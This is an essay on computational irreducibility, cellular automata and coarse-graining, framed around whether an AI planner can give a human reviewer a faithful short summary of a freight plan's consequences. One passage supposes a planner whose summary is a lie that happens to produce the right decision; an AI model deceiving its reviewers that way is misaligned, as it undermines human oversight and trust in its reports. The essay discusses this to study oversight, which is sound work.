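# Computational Irreducibility and the Summary of a Plan's Consequences

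## What it means to summarize the consequences of a plan

A step-by-step process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find out how it turns out with much less work than it takes to run it. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, developed the idea in the 1980s while studying very simple computer programs whose behavior looked too complicated to predict. People often approve plans they cannot work through themselves, relying on a short summary of the consequences. If a plan starts an irreducible process, it is unclear how anyone could produce a reliable summary.

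Suppose an AI system proposes a ten-year freight plan for a region with a busy port. The plan moves container lorries from the valley road to the coast road and onto night trains, sets tolls on 60 stretches of road and changes them every month, and fixes the order of 340 road works. The tolls alone come to 7,200 numbers. An official has one afternoon and a two-page summary to review the plan. Reading the tolls at one minute each would take three working weeks, and would still not show how they affect traffic, rents or the port's trade.

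Below, the AI system is the *planner*, and the official, who must approve or reject the plan, is the *reviewer*. The two pages are a *consequence summary*, a short account for the reviewer of what the plan will bring about.

Karnofsky (2012) proposed this division of labor for AI well before any system could fill the planner's role. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* argued that advanced AI could work much like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Such a "tool" would calculate which action is best and summarize the calculation and the likely intermediate outcomes, but it would not carry out the action. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that the summarizing is itself a hard step. His example was the chess computer Deep Blue, whose full explanation for recommending a pawn move would be a search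 tree of billions of possible move sequences.

The same problem has since appeared with working AI agents. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an overseer has to take in a massive amount of dense material that arrives fast. A reviewer can avoid this by looking only at the top level, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the low-level details.

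### When a summary is faithful

Governments have long had to write summaries of consequences, and two pages is a realistic length. From March 2013 the European Commission used a standard two-page summary sheet for all its impact assessments, according to that year's report of its Impact Assessment Board. British transport officials use a table, for which the Department for Transport's *Guidance for the Senior Responsible Officer* (2018) lists 23 kinds of impact. These range from journey times, noise and accidents to affordability and "severance", where traffic or a new road separates residents from services they use. Each impact can be recorded in a few words, as a figure in real units, as a sum of money or as a score on a scale. The scheme's own promoter usually fills in the table, as the planner would here.

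A summary is good enough, or *faithful*, if it would lead the reviewer to the same decision as full knowledge of the consequences. Let *w* stand for everything that would happen with the plan and without it, *D(w)* for the decision the reviewer would reach knowing all of *w*, and *R(s)* for the decision the reviewer reaches after reading the summary *s*. The summary is faithful when *R(s) = D(w)*. Two possible futures therefore need different summaries if and only if they would lead the reviewer to different decisions, so a faithful summary can leave out nearly everything that would happen.

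What a summary may leave out depends on the reviewer. Suppose the freight plan cuts the average trip from port to city by eight minutes, but also sends 900 more lorries a night down a road between a small town and its hospital. A summary that gives only freight costs and emissions is faithful for a reviewer who decides on those alone. For a reviewer who would reject any plan that cuts a town off from its hospital, the same summary is unfaithful, even if every figure in it is correct. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld make a similar point in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, that whether a detail in a physical model is redundant depends on which aspects of the system the simpler description is meant to capture.

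The definition refers to the decision a reviewer would reach with full knowledge, rather than to criteria written down beforehand, because reviewers may not have a stable list of what they care about. A reviewer might never think of the hospital until somebody mentions it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three user studies on how people check the work of AI agents, and reports that users' criteria for a correct result are subjective and change.

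The British table handles the problem by covering a standard set of impacts, whoever the reviewer is, and leaving the reader to weigh them. The trade publication TransportXtra reported that critics have called the table misleading because it is so brief. The Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026) suggests starting from the decision instead, by asking of any project, "what would need to be true for this to be a bad decision?" A two-page summary built around that question would mostly list conditions under which the reviewer should say no, so it would be useful only if somebody could work out what those conditions are.

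The definition has a loophole. It counts the single word "approve" as a faithful summary whenever approval is the right decision, and it also counts lies that happen to produce the right vote. Yudkowsky saw a version of this danger in a system built to secure good outcomes with no requirement that the user's beliefs be accurate. Such a system might tell the user something false because acting on it turns out well. This honesty problem is serious, but the argument from irreducibility is meant to hold even for an entirely honest planner, so it helps to assume one that would write an accurate and faithful summary if it could.

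### States, shortcuts and interventions

A *micro-state* is the full detail of a system at one moment. For the freight network, it would include the position, load and destination of every lorry, every price, the state of every road surface, and whatever drivers and shippers are about to decide. A *macro-variable* is a quantity that summarizes the micro-state, such as the number of lorries on the valley road. Nearly everything in a consequence summary is a macro-variable. Many micro-states can share the same value of a macro-variable. If four lorries can each take either the coast road or the valley road, there are 16 possible assignments but only five possible values for the number of lorries on the valley road, and six of the 16 assignments put two lorries on each road.

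To *simulate* a process is to work through it step by step. A *shortcut* gives the outcome with much less work. Suppose a lorry starts at depot A and goes round three depots, A, B and C, moving to the next one each day. To find where it is after 1,000 days, one could follow all 1,000 moves, but it is quicker to divide 1,000 by three. The remainder is one, so the lorry is at B. For a million days, the simulation is a thousand times longer, while the division is hardly any longer. Wolfram (1985) remarks in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that much of theoretical physics has consisted of devising shortcuts.

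For some processes nobody has found one, and these can be extremely simple to describe. The standard examples are *cellular automata*. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each updated in steps by a fixed rule that looks only at nearby cells. In the rule known as rule 110 each cell is black or white, and two instructions cover every case:

- A white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbor is black, and otherwise stays white.
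- A black cell turns white if both its neighbors are black, and otherwise stays black.

If Rule 110 starts from one black cell in an endless white row, and 1 stands for black and 0 for white, the first eight rows are 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111, 110001, 1110011 and 11010111. A white cell turns black when its right-hand neighbor is black, so the pattern grows by one cell on the left in each row. A black cell turns white when both its neighbors are black, which is why 111 becomes 1101. The right-hand end stays where it is, but the cells between the two ends are already hard to guess. Rule 110 is also a *universal computer*, which means it can carry out any computation if given the right starting row. Small local rules can therefore produce behavior as complicated as that of any computer program. Whether hauliers reacting to nearby prices and queues do so is a separate question.

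An *intervention* is an action that sets some part of a system from outside, rather than watching it run. For example, painting the one white cell in the row 1101 black by hand makes the next row 11001 instead of 11111, so one changed cell becomes two. In the freight case, watching and intervening can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the present road operator raises the toll whenever traffic is heavy. An observer will then see high tolls together with crowded roads, but setting a high toll on an ordinary Tuesday will probably empty the road.

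A plan is a set of interventions, so a summary of its consequences has to compare what happens with the plan to what happens without it. British transport appraisal does this. Analysts estimate traffic and its effects with and without the project, typically for 60 years ahead, and count the difference as the project's impact. At most one of the two futures will happen, so nobody can check the difference by observation.

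### Four obstacles to prediction

People who doubt that anyone can foresee a plan's consequences may have different obstacles in mind. It helps to ask what would remove each one.

*Chaos* is the rapid growth of small differences in the starting state. If an error in this morning's count of lorries doubles every week, a miscount of one lorry becomes an error of 1,024 after ten weeks. Counting more carefully does not help much, because halving the initial error extends the forecast by only one week. Chaos therefore puts a time limit on detailed prediction. This limit comes from imperfect knowledge of the starting state, and perfect knowledge would remove it. Quanta Magazine (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary demon that could forecast the weather 50 years ahead if it knew the present down to every beat of a butterfly's wing.

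*Computational irreducibility* would remain even then. Anyone can copy down a row of black and white cells without error, and the rule is known exactly. The obstacle is the amount of work. The obvious definition is that nobody can reach step *n* without going through the *n* − 1 steps before it, but Hervé Zwirn, in *Explaining Emergence* (2023), finds this too fragile, because somebody might reach step *n* through *n* − 1 slightly different steps, which would break the definition without saving any work. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, had already given a formal definition that deals with such cases, and proved that for a process that meets it, no computation of the *n*th state can be faster than the simulation itself. More computing power does remove this obstacle, since anyone who can run all the steps gets the answer.

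*Undecidability* is stronger than computational irreducibility, because some questions have no general method for answering them, however much computing anyone does. Wolfram's example is whether a pattern in a cellular automaton will eventually die out. If the pattern is still alive after a billion steps, there is no general way to tell how much longer to wait. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, showed that a single particle moving through a three-dimensional field of forces can behave like a universal computer, so virtually any question about its long-term motion is undecidable even if its starting point is known exactly.

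These questions concern unlimited time, but the freight plan ends after ten years. A finite simulation would answer "How many lorries will use the valley road in year ten?" if the model were right. "Will this way of setting tolls ever lock the network into permanent gridlock?" has no end date and looks more like Wolfram's question. Even that question is decidable for a strictly finite system, because the system must eventually repeat itself. In practice, reaching the repetition can take too long, since even a row of 300 black or white cells has about 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For a plan with an end date, the problem is far more likely to be too much computation than undecidability.

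The remaining obstacle, and perhaps the most common, is missing data or a wrong model, which more computing power can't fix. The 2026 transport review includes accounts of cost estimates based on extremely outdated information. It also warns that too narrow a model will miss knock-on effects. For instance, a better road into a city center brings in more cars, which need somewhere to park.

Errors from a wrong model can also look like chaos. The review describes local economies near a tipping point, where a modest transport improvement may set off a new business cluster, while a large one elsewhere may do almost nothing. The effect depends on exactly how close the economy is to that point, so an analyst who misjudges this slightly will get the outcome badly wrong, even though the calculation is short and no small error grows week by week.

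One obstacle to prediction can reduce another. *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (Braverman et al., 2012) proved that even a small amount of random noise can destroy a system's ability to act as a universal computer and make its long-run statistics efficiently computable. The same noise makes the system's short-run behavior harder to predict.

### Three positions

Wolfram holds that many systems, including natural ones, are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to simulate or observe them. Applied to the freight plan, the argument is that if the region's economy is such a system, there is no shortcut for working out the plan's consequences, so a two-page summary cannot stand in for ten years of events.

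Israeli and Goldenfeld object that people seldom want the full detail. They found that even irreducible systems can have macro-variables that follow simple, predictable rules. If average journey times and total emissions follow such rules, a summary in those terms could be short and accurate.

The economist Friedrich Hayek held that in societies and markets people can predict the kind of pattern that will form but not its particulars, which depend on more facts about individuals than anyone can collect. On this view the reviewer could learn that higher tolls will push freight towards rail, but not which towns will gain or which hauliers will go out of business.

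Wolfram, Hayek, and Israeli and Goldenfeld disagree partly about the source of the difficulty. Wolfram thinks it is the amount of computation, which would remain even if every fact were known, while Hayek thinks it is the missing facts, which a faster computer would not supply. Israeli and Goldenfeld think much of the computation is unnecessary, and whether they are right about the freight plan depends on which outcomes would change the reviewer's mind. Total emissions may well follow a simple rule, but what happens to the town and its hospital may depend on small details, such as which of two roads is closed for repair in the third winter. A simple rule must also keep holding after the planner starts using it to set tolls, and a pattern in last year's traffic may not. The three views also differ in how much information they leave the reviewer. A reviewer who can decide from a range of outcomes,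 or a kind of outcome, needs much less from the two pages than one whose decision depends on what happens to one town.

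## The view that only running the system reveals its outcome

Wolfram's 1985 paper treats a physical system as carrying out a computation, because fixed laws turn its starting state into later states much as a computer turns input into output. Wolfram argues that getting the result sooner requires a more sophisticated computation than the system's own. The lorry going round three depots is easy to predict because division is a far more sophisticated computation than anything the lorry is doing.

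If the system is a universal computer, it can carry out any calculation a forecaster can, so the forecaster has no advantage over it. The clearest case is a computer used to predict itself. Roughly, if some method gave the result of any program in half the steps, the computer could apply the method to the method and get the result in a quarter of the steps, then an eighth, and eventually in no time at all. This is impossible, so no such method exists, and one has to let the computer run or copy its steps to learn what it will do.

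The argument assumes that physics allows no machine more powerful than a universal computer. Wolfram expects this to hold if a region of space can contain only a finite amount of information and information travels at a finite speed. Some computers are faster than others, but the differences grow only polynomially, for instance as the square of the size of the problem. The gap Wolfram has in mind is exponential. For a simple enough rule, finding the color of one cell after 1,000,000 steps takes about as long as reading the seven digits of that number. For a rule that is a universal computer, it takes something like a million steps, and each additional digit multiplies the work by ten.

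By 1985 people knew how to build universal computers out of electric circuits, gases of hard balls bouncing among obstacles, and networks of chemical reactions. Wolfram admitted that these constructions are arcane, and that irreducibility would be rare if it occurred only in them. He argued that it is common, and that systems with shortcuts may be the exception. His main evidence is that scientists study many systems only by simulating them and know few shortcuts. That evidence is fairly weak, because nobody knows how many shortcuts are left to find.

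### A rule with a shortcut, and one with none so far

Rule 102 shows how easy it is to miss a shortcut. A cell is black in the next row if either it or its right-hand neighbor, but not both, is black now. With black as 1 and white as 0, this is addition modulo two, in which 1 + 1 = 0.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, works through the shortcut. Call three neighboring cells *a*, *b* and *c*. After one step the first two have become *a + b* and *b + c*. After two steps the first has become *a + b + b + c*, and since *b + b* is always 0, that is just *a + c*. Two steps therefore amount to adding the cell two places to the right. Doing this twice shows that four steps amount to adding the cell four places to the right, and in general

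*cell i after 2^n steps = starting cell i + starting cell (i + 2^n), modulo two.*

Finding one cell after 1,024 steps takes 524,800 cell updates if we run the rule, but only one addition if we use the formula. The formula also helps when the number of steps is not a power of two. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, we can cover 1,000 steps in six jumps, one for each power of two, and the answer is the sum of 64 starting cells.

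The patterns rule 102 produces give no sign of this. If the starting row is random, the later rows keep looking random. Zwirn and Delahaye compared the work needed to run some of these simple rules from one black cell with the work needed to write down the *n*th row directly. For several rules with intricate patterns, the direct method takes work proportional to *n*, while running the rule takes work proportional to *n*². They could see no direct method for rules 30 and 110.

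Rule 30 differs only slightly from rule 102. A cell's new color is the sum, modulo two, of its left-hand neighbor and a term that is 1 if the cell or its right-hand neighbor is black (or both are) and 0 otherwise. From a single black cell, the first five rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The "or" causes the difficulty, because 1 or 1 is still 1, so terms no longer cancel as they do in rule 102.

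The middle cells of those rows are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the column they form looks like a series of coin tosses. Of its first billion cells, 500,025,038 are black. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered $10,000 each for answers to three questions about this column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the *n*th cell always takes at least about *n* steps of work. All three were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a hobby website about the problem.

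Even if Wolfram is right about how much work is needed, it doesn't follow that only running the rule reveals its outcome. Running the rule to find the millionth cell takes about a trillion cell updates. If at least a million steps are necessary, there could still be a method that takes a few million, which is far less work than running the rule.

Wolfram's comparison with the digits of pi is another reason for caution. Until the 1990s, people assumed that computing the *n*th digit required computing all the earlier ones, but in 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to avoid this. The work still grows at least in proportion to *n*, so a method can skip the intermediate results without saving much work.

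Few proofs about the center column exist. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic, but it remains open whether one does. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that no column ever settles on a single color. Nobody has solved the next case, whether the center column might settle into strict alternation of black and white.

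*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) studies one kind of very fast shortcut, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the binary digits of *n* and outputs the *n*th cell. Any such machine that reads the digits from last to first needs at least 8,191 states, but machines of that size or larger are not ruled out.

### What universality proves

Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is a universal computer, and Zwirn and Delahaye describe it as the simplest rule known to be universal. In rule 110, small patterns travel across a repeating background and change when they collide. Cook showed how to set up the starting row so that some patterns represent data, others represent a program, and the collisions carry out the program.

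Very simple rules may be enough for universality. Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, alternated three trivial rules along a row and found that together they can reproduce rule 110. Random starting rows fell into rule 110's behavior more than 90% of the time. This gives some support to Wolfram's thesis, since hauliers, shippers and road operators could also be described as simple units that follow different rules. But obeying rule 110 doesn't mean that a random row is running a program. It lacks Cook's carefully prepared patterns, and Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) notes in *Setting the Demons Loose* that finding the right starting row for a given computation is extremely hard.

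There is also a proof that some computations cannot be sped up much. By the *time hierarchy theorem*, for example, a computer can solve some problems in about *n*² log² *n* steps but not in *n*², where *n* is the length of the input. The proof constructs a program that reads the text of any other program, runs that program on that same text for a limited number of steps, and then gives the opposite answer. Every program that finishes within the limit gives a different answer from the constructed program on at least one input, so no program that fast can solve the same problem.

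Zwirn and Delahaye use this theorem to show that a universal machine has no large general speed-up. Such a machine runs other programs with only a small loss of time, so a large speed-up for the machine would also greatly speed up every program it can run, including those for which the theorem rules this out.

This makes Wolfram's central claim rigorous, with two limits. It applies only to methods that work for every program, so it does not rule out a fast method for most programs or for the ones somebody cares about. It also holds only in a weaker form for rule 110. Translating a program into a starting row makes it slower, since each step of the program takes many steps of the rule. The result therefore does not rule out a shortcut for rule 110 that saves less than this slowdown.

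### Why "no faster than running it" is hard to define

Suppose a perfect simulation of the freight plan shows that the hospital road will close in year three. The fastest program that gives this answer just prints it. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the same is true of any single finite result, so irreducibility can only be a property of a family of questions, such as "what is the *n*th state?" for every *n*. The freight plan has one starting state and one end date. Calling it irreducible is therefore a claim about some family of plans or time spans to which it belongs, and people who make the claim seldom say which family they mean.

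Speed also depends on the machine. A simple computer with one memory tape needs about *n*² steps to check whether a text of length *n* reads the same backwards, and a computer with two tapes needs about *n*. Even on one kind of machine, a rule can be run slightly faster than step by step. In *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, Natal and Al-saadi (2024) combine several steps of a rule into one larger rule that uses more cells and jumps several steps at once. This works for every one-dimensional cellular automaton, including rules 30 and 110, and cuts the work of simulating *n* steps from around *n*² to around *n*²/log *n*. For a million steps the logarithm (to base two) is about 20, so the saving is small next to that for rule 102. But it makes "no faster than running it" literally false for all these systems, so a usable definition has to rule out only methods that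 take *much* less work.

Zwirn and Delahaye's definition deals with the problem by considering the intermediate results of a computation. Suppose a program computes the first state of a process, then the second, and so on up to the *n*th. Another program is an *approximation* of this one if it produces, in the same order, intermediate results from which one can recover each true state in much less time than an average step of the process takes. A process is irreducible if every program that can find its *n*th state, for all *n*, is an approximation in this sense. Finding the *n*th state of an irreducible process therefore requires computing something close to every earlier state.

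They also considered logical depth, the computing time needed to produce an object from a nearly shortest description of it, but rejected it because a yes-or-no answer is never deep. The reviewer's decision is a yes-or-no answer, though it may still take a very long computation to work out.

The definition has needed revision. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, separates processes that are irreducible at every step from those that are irreducible only at infinitely many steps. If one inserts a 1 after each state of an irreducible process, half of the new sequence is trivial to predict, yet the process seems no less irreducible than before. Zwirn also has to assume that each process has a fastest program, because for some specially constructed problems any program can be replaced by a much faster one.

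Natal and Al-saadi's method may require another change to the definition, which allows no saving beyond a constant factor. Their saving grows slowly with *n*, and it isn't obvious whether it holds on the type of computer that Zwirn and Delahaye use.

A larger difficulty is that nobody has proved that anything meets the definition. Zwirn and Delahaye list candidates, including rule 30, rule 110, the *n*th prime number and the decimal digits of 2^n, but *Explaining Emergence* calls the existence of irreducible functions an open mathematical problem. The claim that an economy or a road network is computationally irreducible is therefore a conjecture, based on an analogy with precisely defined systems whose irreducibility is also conjectural.

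### Irreducible does not mean unpredictable

Suppose the conjecture is true. Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that it would still not make outcomes unpredictable, whichever way one reads "irreducible".

One reading relies on the undecidability of the *halting problem*, which means that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that many methods could still exist, each good for a broad class of cases. Scientists who give up on a universal method can go back to predicting particular things.

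Zwirn's definition concerns how the work grows as *n* goes to infinity, and one objection is that nobody needs predictions for infinite time. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives the example of counting bacteria that double every generation. A program that adds the new bacteria one at a time is impractical for large numbers of generations, because the number of additions also doubles each time. But until about the tenth generation, it takes less work than a badly written program whose work grows much more slowly. Which method takes less work to predict ten years of freight traffic likewise depends on details that a result about infinity leaves out.

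On another interpretation, a process is irreducible if predicting it is *NP-hard*, which roughly means that every known exact method becomes impractically slow as the problem grows. Planning the shortest tour of 100 towns is a standard example. People can still find good approximate tours quickly, and Tabatabaei Ghomi mentions research in which an amoeba did so too. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's finding that irreducible rules such as rule 110 can become predictable when blocks of cells are treated as single cells.

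Prediction comes in degrees. Weather forecasters often use the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. A forecaster who is right on six rainy days out of ten, and 60% confident every time, scores 0.48. One who makes the same calls with 90% confidence scores 0.66. Both scores are far from perfect, but that doesn't make the weather unpredictable. Tabatabaei Ghomi thinks irreducibility rules out only prediction that is perfectly precise, covers every case, or reaches indefinitely far ahead.

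This seems right as a reply to the general claim, and it greatly weakens the word "unpredictable". But it is only limited help to the reviewer, because an approximate answer is useful only if the decision can tolerate the error. For example, a forecast that is right about 95% of the roads may be wrong about the one to the hospital.

An irreducible process can still be predicted in advance, because irreducibility rules out shortcuts through the steps but doesn't limit how fast a computer can simulate them. Suppose the freight network has 50,000 lorries. Ten years of traffic is then about 183 million lorry-days, and even at 10,000 operations for each, an ordinary computer would need only minutes to simulate them. If the simulation were accurate, its result would be ready almost ten years early, without any shortcut. The computer in Wolfram's argument cannot run faster than itself, but an ordinary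 computer can simulate a road network much faster than the traffic moves.

### Carrying the argument over to AI

Wolfram and others have applied the argument to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. An AI system that can write and run programs is a universal computer, apart from limits on memory and time. If nobody can predict in general what a universal computer will do, it seems nobody can guarantee that such a system will act as intended.

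A version of this view can be proved. Suppose a checker could read any toll-control program and determine whether it would ever set a toll of €1,000. For any program *X*, we could write a toll-control program that runs *X* in isolation and, if *X* ever stops, sets a toll of €1,000. Checking this new program would show whether *X* stops. No method can do that for every *X*, so the checker cannot exist. The same reasoning works for nearly any other kind of bad behavior.

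This rules out a checker that works for all programs, but the people who build the planner don't have to accept arbitrary programs. They can put a few lines of code between the planner and the toll gates that lower every toll above €20 to €20. This guarantees that no driver will pay a €1,000 toll, even though nobody has predicted any of the tolls. They can also limit the planner's computing time, so that someone can find out whether it will ever do a particular thing by running it until it stops, at least for a given input.

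Guarantees of this kind may rule out the best plans, because they confine the planner to behavior that people can verify in advance. They also cover only what the planner does. For example, a cap on tolls limits what drivers pay at the gate, but it doesn't show whether the tolls will send lorries past the hospital.

Chess helps show how much worst-case difficulty matters in practice. Wolfram's 1985 paper uses the question of whether a player can always win from a given position as an example of a problem that, mathematicians widely believe, no method can solve in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Sunehag describes a neural network that can play strongly without searching while it chooses a move, because it learned from the values a chess engine's search had already assigned to moves. An opponent could presumably still find positions where the network goes wrong. But a planner that has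 worked on thousands of road networks might foresee much of what happens on the next one in the same way, even if the exact problem has no shortcut.

### From "it can compute anything" to "nobody can foresee this"

The argument against short summaries needs another step to get from the claim that a region's economy can behave like a universal computer to the claim that nobody can foresee what a particular plan will do to it. Universality means that some starting states lead to arbitrarily complicated computations, but not that most do. For example, an all-white row stays white forever under rule 110. A laptop is a universal computer apart from its finite memory, yet when it adds up a column of tolls, anyone with a pencil can work out the result.

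Wolfram's *Principle of Computational Equivalence* is meant to fill this gap. Tabatabaei Ghomi states its main part as the conjecture that any process which doesn't settle into a constant or oscillating pattern is a universal computer. Stated that broadly, the conjecture can't be right, because rule 102 doesn't settle into either pattern when started from a random row, yet it still has a shortcut. Wolfram's own version makes an exception for behavior that is obviously simple. But rule 102's shortcut is obvious only to someone who has done the algebra, which nobody has done for a regional economy.

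The 1985 paper ends with the concession that people may still be able to formulate some questions that simpler computations can answer. Wolfram has since gone further, holding that every irreducible system contains *pockets of reducibility*, aspects of its behavior that have shortcuts. Cellular automata provide examples. Rule 110's pattern from one black cell grows by one cell in each row, so its millionth row is a million cells wide, though finding the colors inside may take an enormous computation. In rule 30, every diagonal parallel to the right-hand edge provably repeats forever, with a period that is a power of two. This regularity does not extend to the center column, which crosses to a deeper diagonal with every row.

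The economy also has pockets of reducibility. Wolfram remarks that shortcuts often take the form of quantities that stay the same, and the number of containers is such a quantity. If the port unloads 5,000 containers a night for the city and the trains can carry 1,200, then the other 3,800 must go by road or pile up on the quay, whatever any haulier decides. A reviewer can learn this from one line of the summary and check it by subtraction. How the 3,800 divide between the coast road and the road past the hospital depends on thousands of separate decisions, and a reviewer can't tell whether that question lies in a pocket just from knowing that pockets always exist.

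## The view that large-scale outcomes are predictable

A liter of air holds more than 10^22 molecules, and each collides with others billions of times a second. Nobody could follow even one of them for long. Yet slowly squeezing the air into half the space at a constant temperature doubles its pressure. Robert Boyle published this law in 1662, before anyone could show that molecules existed.

Mathematicians can now explain why such simple laws hold. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, started from a model in which molecules are hard spheres that collide and obey Newton's laws. They first derived an equation for how many molecules are at each place with each velocity, and from that the standard equations of fluid flow, which don't refer to individual molecules. The pressure can therefore be calculated without following the collisions, even though the collisions themselves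 are still complicated.

Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether the same is true of cellular automata, including those that Wolfram thinks nobody can predict without running them.

### Running first or summarizing first

Their method, which Israeli and Goldenfeld (2005), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, set out in full, replaces a row of cells with a shorter row of coarse cells, and looks for a rule that the shorter row follows. It has four steps:

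1. Choose a block size *N* and divide the row into blocks of *N* cells. With *N* = 3 and two colors, there are eight possible blocks.
2. Work out what happens to each block in *N* steps. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so the result depends only on the block and the two blocks beside it. A computer can run the original rule on every possible stretch of 3*N* cells, which for *N* = 3 means 512 stretches.
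3. Choose a mapping *P* that gives each possible block a single color.
4. Check that the mapping is consistent. If two stretches look the same after mapping, their middle blocks must also look the same *N* steps later. One exception is enough to rule the mapping out, and the search moves on to another.

If a mapping passes, the results define a rule for the coarse cells, and

*P(f_A^(N·t)(a)) = f_B^t(P(a))*

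Here *a* is the starting row, *f_A* is one step of the original rule, *f_B* is one step of the coarse rule, and the superscripts give the number of steps. On the left, we run the original rule for *N·t* steps and then summarize the result. On the right, we summarize the starting row and then run the coarse rule for *t* steps. The two sides must agree exactly for every starting row and every *t*.

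The coarse row has *N* times fewer cells and needs *N* times fewer steps, so blocks of three cut the work to a ninth. That alone is a limited shortcut, because the fraction stays the same however long the process runs. The gain is large when the coarse rule is itself easy to predict.

Rule 102 is a familiar case. If we group its cells in pairs, and make a coarse cell black when exactly one cell of the pair is black, the coarse cells also follow rule 102. Repeating this grouping is another way to arrive at the rule's shortcut.

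Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all 256 "elementary" rules, those with two colors in which a cell's next color depends only on itself and its two neighbors. They found coarse versions of 240. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of them that swap left with right, black with white, or both. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had failed on these only because they lacked computing power. Even if the coarse cells have only two colors, there are 14 mappings to try for blocks of two cells, 65,534 for blocks of four and over four billion for blocks of five.

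The figure of 240 is a less decisive reply to Wolfram than it sounds, because it includes every coarse version, even some that are nearly as complicated as the original and some that contain almost no information.

### Two rules with a simple large-scale version

Rule 146 is one of Israeli and Goldenfeld's best examples. A white cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbors is black, and a black cell stays black only if both neighbors are black. The patterns this rule produces look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and made a coarse cell black only if all three of its cells were black.

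We can work out by hand what happens to these all-black triplets. A black cell that stays black had two black neighbors, so neither neighbor can have just turned from white to black. Three neighboring white cells cannot all turn black at once, because the middle one has no black neighbor. Three black cells in a row can therefore only come from five black cells in a row one step earlier, which came from seven, which came from nine. So a triplet is all black after three steps if and only if it and both neighboring triplets were all black at the start.

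The coarse cells follow rule 128, in which a black cell stays black only if both its neighbors are black, and a white cell stays white. Rule 128 is easy to predict. In rule 146, a black stretch of 300 cells loses one cell at each end per step, so it disappears after 150 steps regardless of the cells around it.

However, the coarse row leaves out nearly everything else. If each starting cell is black or white with equal probability, one triplet in eight is all black. The share falls to one in 512 after three steps and one in 32,768 after six. The coarse row soon turns almost entirely white, while the cells underneath keep producing their random-looking pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld also replaced a starting triplet with a different one that has the same coarse color. The change spread without limit through the original pattern, but the coarse row stayed the same.

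Rule 184 preserves more of the information people might want. It is a simple model of one-lane traffic in which black cells are cars and white cells are empty road. A car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty, and otherwise waits. Cars never appear or disappear. According to *Approximating dynamics of a number-conserving cellular automaton by a finite-dimensional dynamical system* (2026), rule 184 and its mirror image are the only non-trivial elementary rules that keep the number of black cells constant.

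Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the road into pairs of cells and recorded only whether each pair held zero, one or two cars. Under the resulting coarse rule, one car moves from each pair to the next every two steps if the pair behind has a car and the pair ahead is not full, regardless of where the cars are within each pair. In the coarse pattern, empty road appears as white regions, flowing traffic as gray and jams as black.

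The large-scale behavior is even simpler. On a ring road of 1,000 cells with 400 cars, all the cars eventually move at every step. With 600 cars there are only 400 gaps, so only 400 cars can move at a time, and with 700 cars only 300 can. A planner could explain this relationship to an official in one sentence, and it would be correct for every starting arrangement.

*Cellular Automata* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as a common outcome in models of transport. At large scales, the number of cars on a stretch of road changes only as cars enter or leave, and the remaining task is to find how flow depends on density. The review also warns that a good coarse version often has to reproduce correlations as well as averages. In the freight plan, 900 lorries a night could pass the hospital one at a time or all within an hour. The average is the same, but the second pattern would be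 more likely to delay an ambulance.

### A correct summary can be empty

Rule 110 is the most important test of whether large-scale behavior can be predictable when the details are not, because it was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld could cite as proved undecidable. They found two kinds of coarse version of it, and neither is very useful.

One kind of coarse-graining merges blocks whose differences don't matter in the long run. It reduces the 64 possible six-cell blocks to 63, and removes 1,131 of the 4,096 possible 12-cell blocks. This saves some work, but the coarse rule is still undecidable.

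The other kind is perfectly predictable. Rule 110 never produces the block 01010, so that block can appear only in the starting row. If we color it black and every other block of five white, the whole coarse row is white after one coarse step and stays white forever. The coarse row therefore follows rule 0, under which every cell turns white. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that this coarse version is trivial. It is as if the two-page summary of the freight plan contained only the prediction that the port will still be on the coast in ten years. That prediction is reliable, but it wouldn't help an official decide whether to approve the plan.

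They also looked for better examples among other universal computers. One, by Albert and Culik, has cells with 14 possible states, and its rule table leaves some entries blank. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the blanks with "keep the present state", they found a coarse version with four states that never change, which tracks three kinds of lasting structure in the original pattern. This is a real case of an undecidable system with a predictable large scale, but it depends on how they filled the blanks.

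Such a case is also easy to build. Suppose every cell has two parts, one following rule 110 and the other following rule 128. The second part gives a predictable summary of an undecidable system, but only because the two parts don't interact.

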